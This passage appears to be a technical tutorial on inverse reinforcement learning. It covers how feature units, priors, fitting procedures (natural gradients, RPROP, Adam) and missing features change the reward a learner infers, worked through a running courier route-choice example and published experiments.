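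The textbook gives this argument for losses like squared error and notes that the logistic loss does not meet its condition. For a single yes-or-no label, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow. The courier's mixture of choices avoids this problem because its best fit is at a finite sum, ln 4. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) states more generally that, for losses with a unique finite root, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest its starting point in Euclidean distance, whatever the step size, momentum or mini-batch size.

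The starting point therefore also acts as a prior. If the courier's fit starts at (1, 0) in the original units, it ends at (1.193, 0.193), with a 90% chance of choosing E. If the courier had taken A every day, there would be no finite best fit, and weights starting at zero would keep growing in the direction of the feature difference between A and B. With more training, the predicted chance of E would approach 100% in the original units, but zero if smoothness were multiplied by 10. The trips contain no information about which prediction is right.

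### Choosing a common scale

Some rescaling is useful for purely numerical reasons. Large feature values can cause imprecision or make the optimisation fail when they enter an exponential, as Erickson (2020) notes in *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model*. Erickson describes normalisation as harmless for prediction and shows how to recover the unscaled coefficients. With a penalty on the weights, converting them back still restores the units but does not undo the scaling's effect on the fit.

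#### Fixed physical ranges

One option is to divide each feature by a range chosen in advance, such as 50 kilometres per hour for speed. The original units then cancel, and the same scale applies to every data set. A user who then puts the same prior on every weight assumes that crossing the full range of one feature is likely to matter about as much as crossing the full range of another.

This assumption is easy to state and discuss with someone who knows the task, which is its main advantage over a scale that a program computes from the data. But the scale depends heavily on the endpoints of the range. Including one motorway might raise the range of speed from 50 to 120 kilometres per hour, a factor of 2.4, which would be more than enough to reverse the preference between routes E and F.

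#### Standard deviations

Another option is to divide each feature by its standard deviation over a set of routes or trajectories. This reduces the influence of a single extreme value and removes the effect of units, but it does not remove the effect of mixing features.

Suppose the reference set consists of four equally likely routes, with B at (0, 0), A at (1, 1), C at (1, 0) and D at (0, 1). Speed and smoothness are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. After standardisation, the smallest-norm fit again gives weights of (0.693, 0.693). The features "speed" and "speed plus smoothness" can express the same rewards, but standardising them instead gives weights of 0.924 on speed and 0.462 on smoothness in the original units. The chance of choosing E then rises from 67% to 80%.

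#### A penalty that ignores linear transformations

The full covariance matrix solves both problems. Choose a reference policy that does not depend on how anyone writes the features, such as picking among all available routes at random. Let f be the vector of summed features along a trajectory and Σ its covariance matrix under that policy. Then use the penalty

(α/2)θᵀΣθ.

The quantity θᵀΣθ is the variance of the total reward θ·f under the reference policy. It depends on the reward itself, so rewriting the reward in other features cannot change it. The algebra confirms this. If φ′ = Aφ with A invertible, then f′ = Af, Σ′ = AΣAᵀ and θ′ = A⁻ᵀθ, so

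θ′ᵀΣ′θ′ = θᵀA⁻¹(AΣAᵀ)A⁻ᵀθ = θᵀΣθ.

For the four routes, Σ is a quarter of the identity matrix. Multiplying smoothness by 10 raises its variance from 0.25 to 25, and the fit gives weights of 0.693 and 0.0693 on the new features. These weights represent the original reward exactly, so the chance of choosing E stays at 67%. Duplicating a feature also has no effect, because two copies, each with half the weight, produce the same reward and therefore the same variance.

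The corresponding feature-matching problem measures a mismatch d by dᵀΣ⁻¹d instead of its squared Euclidean length. An invertible transformation A of the features also leaves this distance unchanged, because the factors of A cancel in the same way. An approximate matching algorithm could use this distance in its stopping test.

The fit now depends on the choice of reference policy, as it previously depended on the choice of units. If the standard deviation of smoothness were twice that of speed among the reference routes, and the two were uncorrelated, a given weight on smoothness would create larger differences in reward than the same weight on speed, and so incur a larger penalty. The fitted weights would shift to (1.109, 0.277), with an 87% chance of choosing E. If the reference policy chose only between A and B, the penalty would depend only on the sum of the weights and would not determine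 how that sum is split between them. The reference routes should therefore cover the choices the user will need to predict.

The L1 penalty has no equally simple fix because it treats features separately. Multiplying each |θᵢ| by the standard deviation of feature i removes the effect of units, but which weights become zero still depends on how the designer combines the quantities into features.

#### The spread within the demonstrations

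One option is to estimate the standard deviations from the expert's own trajectories, which are already available. Dudík and colleagues did the equivalent in their species model, setting each L1 coefficient to β₀σᵢ/√m, where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation in the sample, m is the sample size and β₀ is a single constant that the user tunes. This is equivalent to dividing every feature by its sample standard deviation and applying the same penalty to all features.

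There is a sound statistical reason for dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, σᵢ. The error in an average over m samples is roughly proportional to σᵢ/√m, so a feature that varies little has a precisely known average and needs only a small tolerance. But σᵢ also depends on the expert's choices. If the expert controls a feature tightly, σᵢ will be small. Dividing by it makes the feature's values large, so the penalty hardly restrains the feature's effect on the reward.

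Suppose speed and smoothness both have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the city's routes. In a longer log of the courier's trips, the standard deviation of speed is still 0.5, but that of smoothness is only 0.05 because the courier avoids rough streets. Scaling by the standard deviations across the city's routes gives weights of (0.693, 0.693) and a 67% chance of choosing E. Scaling by those in the trip log makes smoothness ten times larger relative to speed, which gives weights of (0.014, 1.373) and a 21% chance of choosing E.

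Tight control is evidence that the courier cares about smoothness, which could be used to defend the second answer. But a likelihood fitted to the whole log would already account for that evidence, so building it into the prior as well would count it twice. A small spread may also have nothing to do with preference. If the courier's district happened to have uniformly smooth streets, the same scaling would inflate smoothness even for someone indifferent to it. In the extreme case, an expert who never collides has a collision feature with zero standard deviation, so scaling would require dividing by zero. Dudík and colleagues' theory suggests using a slightly larger variance than the sample's, which prevents division by zero but still counts the evidence twice.

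### The length of the weights and the rationality parameter

A penalty on the weights θ also affects how reliable the expert appears to be, because behaviour under the Boltzmann model depends only on the product βθ. Demonstrations from one environment cannot separate the length of θ from β, however many there are.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) resolve this by restricting θ to length 1, so that β equals the length of the unrestricted weights. They need a convention because they compare values of β to judge how well a robot's features explain a person's behaviour. But the length of the weights still depends on the features' units. The courier's smallest-norm fit gives β = 0.98 in the original units and β = 0.14 when smoothness is multiplied by 10. The courier seems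 seven times less rational after the change, although both fits predict the same 80% share for A.

A uniform prior over directions has the same problem. In the original units, it gives a 50% chance that smoothness has a larger absolute weight than speed. Multiplying smoothness by 10 raises that chance to 94%, because smoothness then has the larger absolute weight in the original units whenever the weight vector is more than 5.7 degrees from the speed axis. Requiring θᵀΣθ = 1 avoids both problems. With the four reference routes, the reward (0.693, 0.693) has β = 0.49 in any units, where β is the standard deviation of the fitted reward under the reference policy, relative to the model's noise.

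Economists face the same ambiguity in discrete choice models. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a random preference shock of scale σ is added to each action's value, and a person chooses the action with the highest total. The choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/σ), so σ is the inverse of β. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes the usual solution of fixing the scale of the random term and estimating all the coefficients. A traveller whose estimated coefficients are twice as large as another's may have stronger preferences or may choose less randomly.

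Dividing one coefficient by another removes their common scale. For instance, dividing a feature's coefficient by the cost coefficient gives how much a traveller would pay for an improvement in that feature. But the cost coefficient does not always indicate the overall scale. The paper notes that people may differ in sensitivity to cost alone, so differences in this coefficient need not reflect differences in randomness.

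Some choice models have several noise scales. A nested logit model groups similar alternatives, such as motorway routes, and gives each group its own scale. *Nested logit* (2026) shows that the user must fix exactly one of these scales, however many levels the groups form, and that the estimated coefficients absorb the fixed scale. If the top scale is fixed at 1 and a lower group's scale is 2, fixing the lower scale at 1 instead doubles every coefficient without changing any probability. To compare coefficients between studies, readers therefore need to know which scale each study fixed, as well as the units of the features.

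### Priors on changes and rank

Some recent methods learn the features and use a different kind of prior to choose among rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time. Their first prior favors the reward with the fewest changes that still explains the policy. Multiplying the whole reward by a constant doesn't affect the number of changes. However, the method fixes the entropy weight, which plays the role of σ, at 1 throughout. If an agent's choices became noisier while its preferences stayed constant, the method could wrongly infer that the reward had changed.

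This prior strongly influences the results when data are limited. In a 5-by-5 gridworld with five true changes, the algorithm found all five when it had the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found an average of 1.1.

Shehab and colleagues' second prior assumes that a few unknown features explain the reward at every time step. A matrix whose columns each list the rewards at one time step then has low rank. Since minimising rank is hard, they minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Unlike rank, the nuclear norm grows in proportion to the size of the reward. It also gives every state-action pair equal influence, so dividing one grid cell into two identical cells makes that place count for more. The way the user divides up the environment therefore introduces an assumption, much as the choice of units does when the features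 are known. The features and weights are not unique, because an invertible matrix can mix them without changing the reward. Before comparing the recovered weights with the true ones, they align the features and standardise the weights.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank prior to pool data from many agents with different rewards in the same environment. The method expresses the log-odds of each agent's actions as a weighted sum of a few shared functions, and penalises the squared sizes of both the functions and the weights. Doubling a function and halving its weights leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the penalty determines the balance between them, and the total is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on the log-odds. Users therefore don't have to choose feature units. The method still sets the entropy weight to 1 for every agent,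 so it cannot distinguish a noisy agent from one with weak preferences. Low rank is an approximation here too, since, as the paper notes, even rewards built from a few features can produce log-odds of higher rank.

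## Choosing a fitting procedure that tolerates mixed and noisy features

A designer who has fixed the units of every feature may still have mixed several quantities together or measured them badly. According to Arora and Doshi, one can respond to doubtful features by making them more accurate or by making the method less sensitive to their errors. Policy matching takes the second approach. Neu and Szepesvári developed it in 2007 after noticing the scaling problem in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, and they tested it on deliberately mixed and corrupted features.

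### How policy matching works

The learner knows the transition probabilities. From the demonstrations it estimates ρ(s), the fraction of time the expert spends in state s, and π_E(a|s), the fraction of visits to s on which the expert takes action a. It then looks for reward weights θ whose policy π_θ minimises the squared loss

J(θ) = Σ ρ(s) [π_θ(a|s) − π_E(a|s)]²,

summed over all states and actions. Each round has five steps.

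1. Solve the decision process for the current weights. This gives the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state.
2. Turn these values into a Boltzmann policy with rationality parameter β. A strictly optimal policy would be no use here, because it stays constant as the weights change and then jumps to another action.
3. Find Ψ(s, a), the vector of derivatives of Q(s, a) with respect to the weights.
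4. Use Ψ to calculate how each action probability responds to each weight, and from that the gradient ∇J.
5. Change the weights in a direction that reduces J.

The third step looks hard, since changing the weights also changes which actions are optimal. Neu and Szepesvári show that for a linear reward the derivatives satisfy

Ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) π\*(b|s′) Ψ(s′, b),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and actions b, and π\* is an optimal policy for the current weights. The equation has the same form as the one for Q, with features in place of the reward, so a program can solve it one feature at a time. As Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, its solution is the vector of feature expectations after taking action a in state s.

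The equation holds π\* fixed because a very small change in the weights alters the best action only where two actions are tied. Neu and Szepesvári prove that such ties prevent differentiation only on a set of weights with measure zero. That set usually includes zero weights, which make every action tied, so a program should start from small random weights. For the courier, fitting can safely start from zero because the courier makes a single choice with no later actions.

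The fourth step uses the derivative of the Boltzmann formula:

∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θₖ = β π_θ(a|s) [Ψₖ(s, a) − Σ π_θ(b|s) Ψₖ(s, b)].

Raising the weight on feature k makes an action more likely if that action leads to more of the feature than the policy's average action does.

### Natural gradients

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −α∇J, where α is the learning rate. It measures a step by how much the weights change, which depends on the features' units. The natural gradient instead measures a step by how much the policy changes.

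Let h(θ) be the policy that the weights produce, and let D = h′(θ) be the matrix of its derivatives, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each weight. A small change Δ in the weights moves the policy by about DΔ. The squared length of this movement is ΔᵀGΔ, where G = DᵀD. Among all changes that move the policy equally far, −G⁻¹∇J points in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Neu and Szepesvári's update is

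θ ← θ − αG†∇J,

where G† is the pseudoinverse of G, which equals G⁻¹ whenever an inverse exists.

Now replace the features φ with φ′ = Aφ, where A is invertible. Weights θ′ on the new features give the same reward as θ = Aᵀθ′ on the old ones. By the chain rule the new gradient is A∇J and the new derivative matrix is DAᵀ, so the new G is AGAᵀ. If G has an inverse, the step in the new weights is

(AGAᵀ)⁻¹A∇J = A⁻ᵀG⁻¹A⁻¹A∇J = A⁻ᵀG⁻¹∇J.

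Multiplying by Aᵀ to return to the old weights gives G⁻¹∇J, the original step. Two runs that start from the same reward therefore have the same reward at every round, however the designer scaled or mixed the features. For plain gradients, the same conversion gives AᵀA∇J, so the path changes unless A is a rotation or reflection.

The result holds for steps of any size because the weights transform linearly. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, note that for general changes of parameters, natural gradients follow the same path only when the steps are infinitesimal. The proof also doesn't use the squared loss, so the same correction works for a likelihood.

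### When G has no inverse

G has no inverse if some change in the weights leaves the policy the same to first order. This happens in the courier's choice between routes A and B, because the probability of each route depends only on the sum of the speed and smoothness weights. When both weights are zero, G is 0.125 times a two-by-two matrix of ones.

Many steps then have the same effect on the policy. *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) explains that the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest Euclidean length. That length depends on the features' units. In the original units, the courier's first step raises both weights by 1.2α. If smoothness is multiplied by 10, the first step raises the smoothness weight by 2.376α and the other weight by 0.024α, converted to the original units. The increases add up to 2.4α in both cases, so the predicted share of route A rises equally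 fast.

van Oostrum and colleagues prove this in general: with the pseudoinverse, the immediate movement of the model is independent of the parameters' units, but the movement of the parameters is not. They argue that only the model's movement matters, since it determines performance. In inverse reinforcement learning this holds only if the user will never need to predict new choices. After fitting, the courier's chance of choosing route C over D is 50% in the original units and 20% with smoothness multiplied by 10, exactly as with plain gradients.

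One remedy is to include the new choices in the decision process, even though they don't appear in the demonstrations. Neu and Szepesvári's G covers every state, including those the expert never visited. If the courier's model also contains the choice between C and D, which depends on the difference between the weights, G has an inverse. The method then raises both weights equally in any units, because changing the prediction for C and D would change the policy without reducing the loss.

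The trips still contain no evidence about C and D, so the 50% prediction comes from the starting weights. The result also depends on which extra decisions the model contains. If it contains routes E and F instead, the fit ends at weights of 0.462 and 0.924 and gives E and F a 50% chance each, whereas the even split gives E a 67% chance.

Damping is another common way to handle a matrix without an inverse. It adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to G, which makes the step depend on the features' units again. Adding a multiple of Σ, the covariance matrix of the features under a reference policy, avoids this because Σ and G change in the same way when the features are transformed.

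### RPROP and Adam

G has a row and a column for every weight, so a reward with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Many methods that need less memory adjust each weight's step separately. *A Direct Adaptive Method for Faster Backpropagation Learning* (Riedmiller and Braun, 1993) introduced one called RPROP, which uses only the signs of the derivatives.

RPROP gives every weight its own step size, initially 0.1. It uses only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 1,000. If the sign stays the same from one round to the next, the step size grows by a factor of 1.2. If the sign flips, the last step went past a minimum, so the algorithm undoes that step and halves the step size.

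RPROP reduces the effect of bad units but does not remove it. Multiplying a feature by a positive number λ leaves the sign of the derivative with respect to its weight unchanged, but a step of 0.1 in the new weight changes the reward λ times as much as before. For plain gradients the factor is λ², because the derivative is also multiplied by λ. Mixing the features can also change the signs of the derivatives.

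Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, has a similar property. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes that multiplying each weight's gradient by a positive constant does not change Adam's steps if ε, a small number added to the denominator, is zero. Rescaling a feature also changes how much a given step in its weight alters the reward, so the reward Adam fits can still depend on units.

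The table shows the courier's predicted chance of choosing C over D after fits that start from zero weights. All the fits predict that the courier chooses A over B 80% of the time. In the last column, the designer has mixed speed and smoothness by rotating the feature axes by 30 degrees.

| Procedure | Original features | Smoothness multiplied by 10 | Features rotated by 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 50% | 20% | 50% |
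| RPROP, or Adam with ε = 0 | 50% | 24% | 31% |
| Natural gradients, model with A and B only | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Natural gradients, model with C and D as well | 50% | 50% | 50% |

RPROP and Adam are the only procedures here that a rotation affects. When the demonstrations determine all the weights and the loss has a single minimum, the differences between procedures affect only how fast they converge.

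### The grid-world test

Neu and Szepesvári's main experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, each moving the agent in the intended direction 70% of the time. They built the reward from five essentially random features, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The training data were ten 100-step trajectories from an optimal policy.

They compared Abbeel and Ng's margin algorithm, which they call "max margin", with three versions of policy matching that used natural gradients, RPROP and plain gradients. In one test they mixed the features with an invertible matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1. In another they added random noise to each feature, up to half its maximum value in either direction. The table gives the mean squared policy error, with the deviation in parentheses.

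| Method | Original features | Mixed features | Noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

If both policies are deterministic, each state where they differ adds twice its share of the expert's time to the error. An error of 0.2473 then means they disagree for about 12% of the expert's time, and an error of 0.0163 means less than 1%.

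Natural gradients had the lowest error with mixed and noisy features, followed by RPROP. Plain gradients took longer on mixed features but eventually found good solutions. The AᵀA factor predicts this slowdown. Because every entry of the mixing matrix is positive, each new feature contains much the same sum of the old ones. Plain gradients adjust the weight on that sum quickly but adjust the weights on the smaller differences between features slowly.

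#### How far to trust the numbers

The invariance proof implies that natural gradients should have the same error on original and mixed features if nothing else changes, but the table gives errors of 0.0051 and 0. Something else must therefore have differed between the two tests, such as the starting reward, the learning rate or the random problems. Gaps of about this size elsewhere in the table may have the same cause.

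The entry for plain gradients on the original features is also odd, because its deviation is six times its mean. The error is never negative, so if this is a standard deviation, a ratio that high requires more than 30 runs, nearly all with errors close to zero. The paper's grid-world graphs average 10 and 25 runs, and it does not state how many runs the table covers. The entry may be a misprint, so it is weak evidence that plain gradients are best when the features are right. A separate graph offers better support, at least for small samples. In it, plain gradients did best with few demonstrations, and natural gradients overtook them as the number grew.

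Max margin's error rose from 0.0473 to 0.0702 when the features were mixed. With 25 runs, the standard error of the first figure would be about 0.03, so the rise could be due to chance. The gap between max margin and natural gradients on mixed features is much clearer.

Some choices in the experiment favoured policy matching. Neu and Szepesvári scored methods by squared policy error, which policy matching minimises and max margin does not. But a policy that takes different actions from the expert may still earn the same reward. They also tuned the learning rates by hand. Another choice favoured max margin, because they scored it by the best policy it found in 100 rounds, which a real user could not identify without knowing the expert's full policy.

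The problems were also tiny and possibly too easy. Ratia and colleagues argue that random rewards produce tasks with little structure, in which a learner can do well just by finding the goal. One combination of the techniques, RPROP applied to natural gradients, gave much worse results than the other methods. This may be because following the sign of each component of a natural gradient can increase the loss, whereas sufficiently small steps against the signs of the plain gradient always reduce it.

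### Why noise is a different problem from mixing

Mixing the features with an invertible matrix leaves the true reward in their span, so a good enough search can recover the expert's policy. Noise usually moves the true reward out of the span, so no choice of weights can reproduce it exactly.

Suppose the courier values speed and smoothness at 0.693 each and knows the true scores of four routes. The learner's sensor is badly mounted and has errors of up to 0.5.

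| Route | Speed | True smoothness | Recorded smoothness | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.386 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.693 |

Only differences in reward affect the courier's choices. A and C have equal speed and differ by 0.4 in recorded smoothness, so explaining their reward difference of 0.693 requires a smoothness weight of 1.733. B and D also have equal speed and the same reward difference, but they differ by 0.5 in recorded smoothness, which requires a weight of 1.386. No single weight fits both pairs, so the learner has to compromise. More demonstrations would make the compromise more precise but would not correct the sensor's error.

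The noise in the 2007 test was large. If a feature's values were spread evenly between 0 and its maximum, the added noise would have the same variance as the feature. In an ordinary regression with uncorrelated features, that much noise would roughly halve the fitted weight.

The invariance proof covers only linear transformations, so it does not explain why natural gradients did so well with noisy features. All three versions of policy matching minimise the same loss over the same set of rewards, so the lowest achievable loss is the same for each. The gap between 0.0163 and 0.1377 most likely arose because plain gradients stopped too early or reached a poor local minimum. In their later work on parsing, Neu and Szepesvári point out that the squared loss is convex only when the expert is deterministic and visits every state. The test shows that the noisy features could still express a reward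 close enough to the expert's, and that natural gradients and RPROP found it more reliably. It does not show that either method works when the features cannot express such a reward.

### Sailing and the 2012 comparison

Neu and Szepesvári's other test was a sailing problem, in which a boat must cross a lake as quickly as possible while the wind changes at random. The reward has six features, such as sailing away from the wind or across it. Five have weights between −1 and −4, but sailing directly into the wind has a weight of −100,000. On a lake of 4 by 4 waypoints, averaged over five runs, natural gradients led to the wrong action in clearly fewer states than max margin. Neu and Szepesvári did not mix the features or add noise in this test, and they counted a move into the wind the same as any other mistake.

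Ratia and colleagues returned to the sailing problem in 2012, this time measuring the reward each learned policy earned. They compared policy matching with Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights and with a maximum likelihood method, which chooses the weights that make the expert's actions most probable under the Boltzmann model. Each learner had 5,120 demonstrations, and the results below are averages over ten runs. The expert's reward was −11.76.

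| Method | Reward earned | States with the expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 93.9% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | 90.9% |
| Multiplicative weights | −15,440 | 83.9% |

Policy matching agreed with the expert almost as often as maximum likelihood did, but it received far less reward. Ratia and colleagues found that most of the loss came from a few moves into the wind. If we ignore discounting, one such move in about 60 trips would account for policy matching's result.

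The difference between the two loss functions is a plausible explanation. Suppose the expert always takes one of two actions, and the current model gives that action a probability p of 1%. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the difference in value between the actions is 0.99β. The slope of the squared loss is only 0.04β, because it contains the factor p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. Plain gradient descent on the squared loss can therefore stall when the model strongly favors the wrong action. Natural gradients can counteract this, since G contains the square of the same factor, but Ratia and colleagues do not mention using them.

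The exact size of the gaps is unreliable, because the result for multiplicative weights depends heavily on which formula is used to calculate the derivative. The paper reports results for two formulas. The second is described as an approximation, but the two are algebraically identical when they use the same optimal policy. Multiplicative weights scored −15,440 with the first formula and −395 with the second, so numerical error, ties between actions or chance must explain the change. Maximum likelihood scored −11.76 with both.

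The methods' results were closer on two grid worlds designed to have more structure. In one, the agent had to follow a narrow passage beside a pit. All three methods earned more than 0.95 there, and maximum likelihood came closest to the expert's 0.996, at 0.987.

The study provides little evidence about badly scaled features, because Ratia and colleagues never rescaled, mixed or corrupted the features. Their maximum likelihood method also requires non-negative weights that sum to 1, so its results depend on the features' units. In the original units, with β = 1, the method would predict that the courier takes route A 73% of the time, however the weights were split. If smoothness were multiplied by 10, the method could fit the observed 80% exactly.

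A much larger experiment found less difference between the squared loss and the likelihood. Neu and Szepesvári fitted 3,392 weights for parsing sentences, using about 30,000 hours of computing time. Policy matching, maximum entropy and maximum margin planning significantly outperformed the projection algorithm, multiplicative weights and a perceptron. On a single test set, policy matching reduced the baseline's error by 26.5% and maximum entropy by 20.7%, but cross-validation found no significant difference between them. All the features were binary, so it did not test scaling either.

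### Later evidence from neural networks

A neural reward function learns its own combinations of the inputs, so a mixed set of inputs does not restrict it the way it restricts a linear reward. The optimiser may still depend on how the designer presents the inputs. *Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization* (2025) notes that a full-matrix version of the adaptive optimiser Adagrad does not depend on rotations. Few people use this version because it must compute a matrix root at every step.

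Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, measured how rotating a network's weights affects training with Adam. Rotating all the weights together slowed a language model's training by 16% and an image transformer's by 96%. Rotating only the weights that lead into the same neuron caused no significant slowdown. This last result is closer to the case of mixed inputs, because rotating a network's inputs is equivalent to rotating the weights that lead into each neuron of its first layer. It suggests that mixed inputs need not slow Adam much, though the experiments did not involve learning rewards.

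When several solutions fit the data, an optimiser's training speed does not indicate which one it will reach. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) used nine optimisers to try to recover a hidden matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Four of them, including gradient descent, follow paths that do not depend on how the model's internal coordinates are rotated. These four came closer to the hidden matrix than the other five, including Adam, whose paths depend on the rotation. In tests on images with many colour bands, lowering Adam's learning rate did not make its solution match gradient descent's.

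However, independence from rotation did not guarantee a good answer, since another optimiser that Singh built to have this property did worse than Adam. The hidden matrix was also simple, which suits gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions. When demonstrations leave the reward undetermined, that tendency could lead to the right reward or a wrong one.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the closest large test in imitation learning, reported in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. In adversarial imitation, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and its output serves as the learner's reward. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, such as walking and hammering a nail, and varied settings including whether to rescale every input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

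In experiments by Orsini and colleagues, rescaling often made more difference than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It greatly improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others. The task also determined whether it was better to compute the means and standard deviations from the expert's demonstrations or from the learner's own experience. Because they rescaled the inputs to the policy and value networks as well as the discriminator, they could not tell how much of the effect came from the learned reward. To isolate the reward's contribution, a user could rescale only the discriminator's inputs and compare the resulting policies on their own task.

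## Working out what is lost when a relevant feature is missing

No fitting procedure can put weight on a feature the learner does not have. Suppose the courier's true weights are 0.386 on speed and 1 on smoothness, but the learner's only feature is speed. Route A beats route B by one unit on both features, and the courier takes A on 80% of days. A weight of 1.386 on speed alone reproduces that share, so the learner gives speed the combined weight of both features.

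If the courier then chooses between C and D, where C is one unit faster and one unit rougher, the learner predicts an 80% chance of C. The true difference in reward is 0.386 − 1 = −0.614, which gives a 35% chance. Observing more trips between A and B would not reveal the error, because the learner already predicts the correct probabilities for that choice.

### How the remaining features absorb the missing weight

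Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For linear regression it has an exact formula, which *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) states. Let W be the features the learner has, Z the missing ones, and θ₀ and γ₀ their true weights. With unlimited data, least squares gives the features in W the weights

θ₀ + E[WWᵀ]⁻¹E[WZᵀ]γ₀.

The matrix in front of γ₀ holds the coefficients for predicting each missing feature from the retained ones. The estimated weight on a retained feature therefore includes each missing feature's weight multiplied by the corresponding coefficient. In the courier's case, W and Z are the differences in speed and smoothness between the two routes on offer. For A and B these differences are always equal, so the full smoothness weight of 1 is added to the weight on speed. If A had been only half a unit smoother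 than B, half of it would have been added.

A missing feature can be a combination of variables that were measured. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) includes a test in which the true reward depends on products of state variables, but the learner's features include only their squares. A learner would have the same problem with a courier who minds rough streets only at high speed if its features included speed and smoothness but not their product.

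The linear formula is only approximate for a Boltzmann expert. Suppose the courier's log also contains choices between C and D. In each pair, one route is a unit faster than the other, so a learner whose only feature is speed cannot tell the pairs apart. It therefore fits the overall share of trips on which the courier took the faster route.

| Share of choices that were between A and B | Fitted weight on speed | Predicted chance of the faster route |
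|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.386 | 80% |
| 90% | 1.126 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.305 | 58% |
| 0% | −0.614 | 35% |

The courier's true weight on speed is 0.386 in every row. In the last row the fitted weight is negative, as if the courier disliked speed. In the third row speed and smoothness are uncorrelated, so the linear formula predicts no bias, yet the fitted weight is still too small. Because smoothness is missing from the learner's features, its effect on the courier's choices looks like randomness, and the Boltzmann model fits more random choices with smaller weights.

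According to *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026), maximum likelihood in such cases converges to the weights that minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The average is taken over choice situations, in proportion to how often each occurs. The paper calls these weights "least false". *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls them the pseudo-true parameter and stresses that they are the actual target of the fit. This target depends on the mix of choices in the log as well as on the courier, which is why the table's rows differ.

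A longer log brings the estimate closer to the pseudo-true value but not to 0.386. The same holds for rewards learned from people's comparisons of trajectories. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives an error bound in which more comparisons reduce the statistical error but not the error from perturbed features.

Other fitting rules have different targets. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to find the reward closest to a given set of features. The residual measures how much of that reward the features cannot express.

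### What the quality of the fit shows

A learner with a missing feature can predict held-out demonstrations well, since these usually have the same correlations as the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once an agent optimises it. The agent's search can break the correlation that made the reward look right. For example, an agent that maximises speed looks for the fastest streets in the city, and some of these may be rough even if most fast streets are smooth.

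A model can omit long-term goals in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person loves boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict more of them, but a small error in how it links the tasks to the goal might bring its accuracy below 99%. Selecting models by predictive accuracy would then favour the wrong reward.

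If the missing variable is unrelated to every recorded feature, none of them can take on its weight, and the expert's choices seem erratic. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who always use treatment A for low blood pressure, which 25% of patients have, and treatment B for high blood pressure. If the data omit blood pressure, a standard method may assign B the higher reward and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, B's reward would exceed A's by ln 3, or 1.10, for every patient. The data are equally consistent with doctors who never made a mistake, and economists usually start from this second interpretation. As Rawat and Rust explain, discrete choice models assume that the analyst sees only part of what the person sees, so a deterministic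 policy looks random to the analyst.

Benac and colleagues measured how the fit changed as they hid variables. In a simulated cancer treatment with 30 monthly decisions on chemotherapy, a standard method matched 93.7% of the expert's actions when it lacked only the least informative variable. It matched 91.7% with the time step and two of the tissue measurements, and 87.9% with the time step alone. On intensive care records of low blood pressure, accuracy was 63.2% with all 14 recorded clinical variables and 54.8% with only the time. The reward was a neural network, so the restriction to linear rewards cannot explain these drops.

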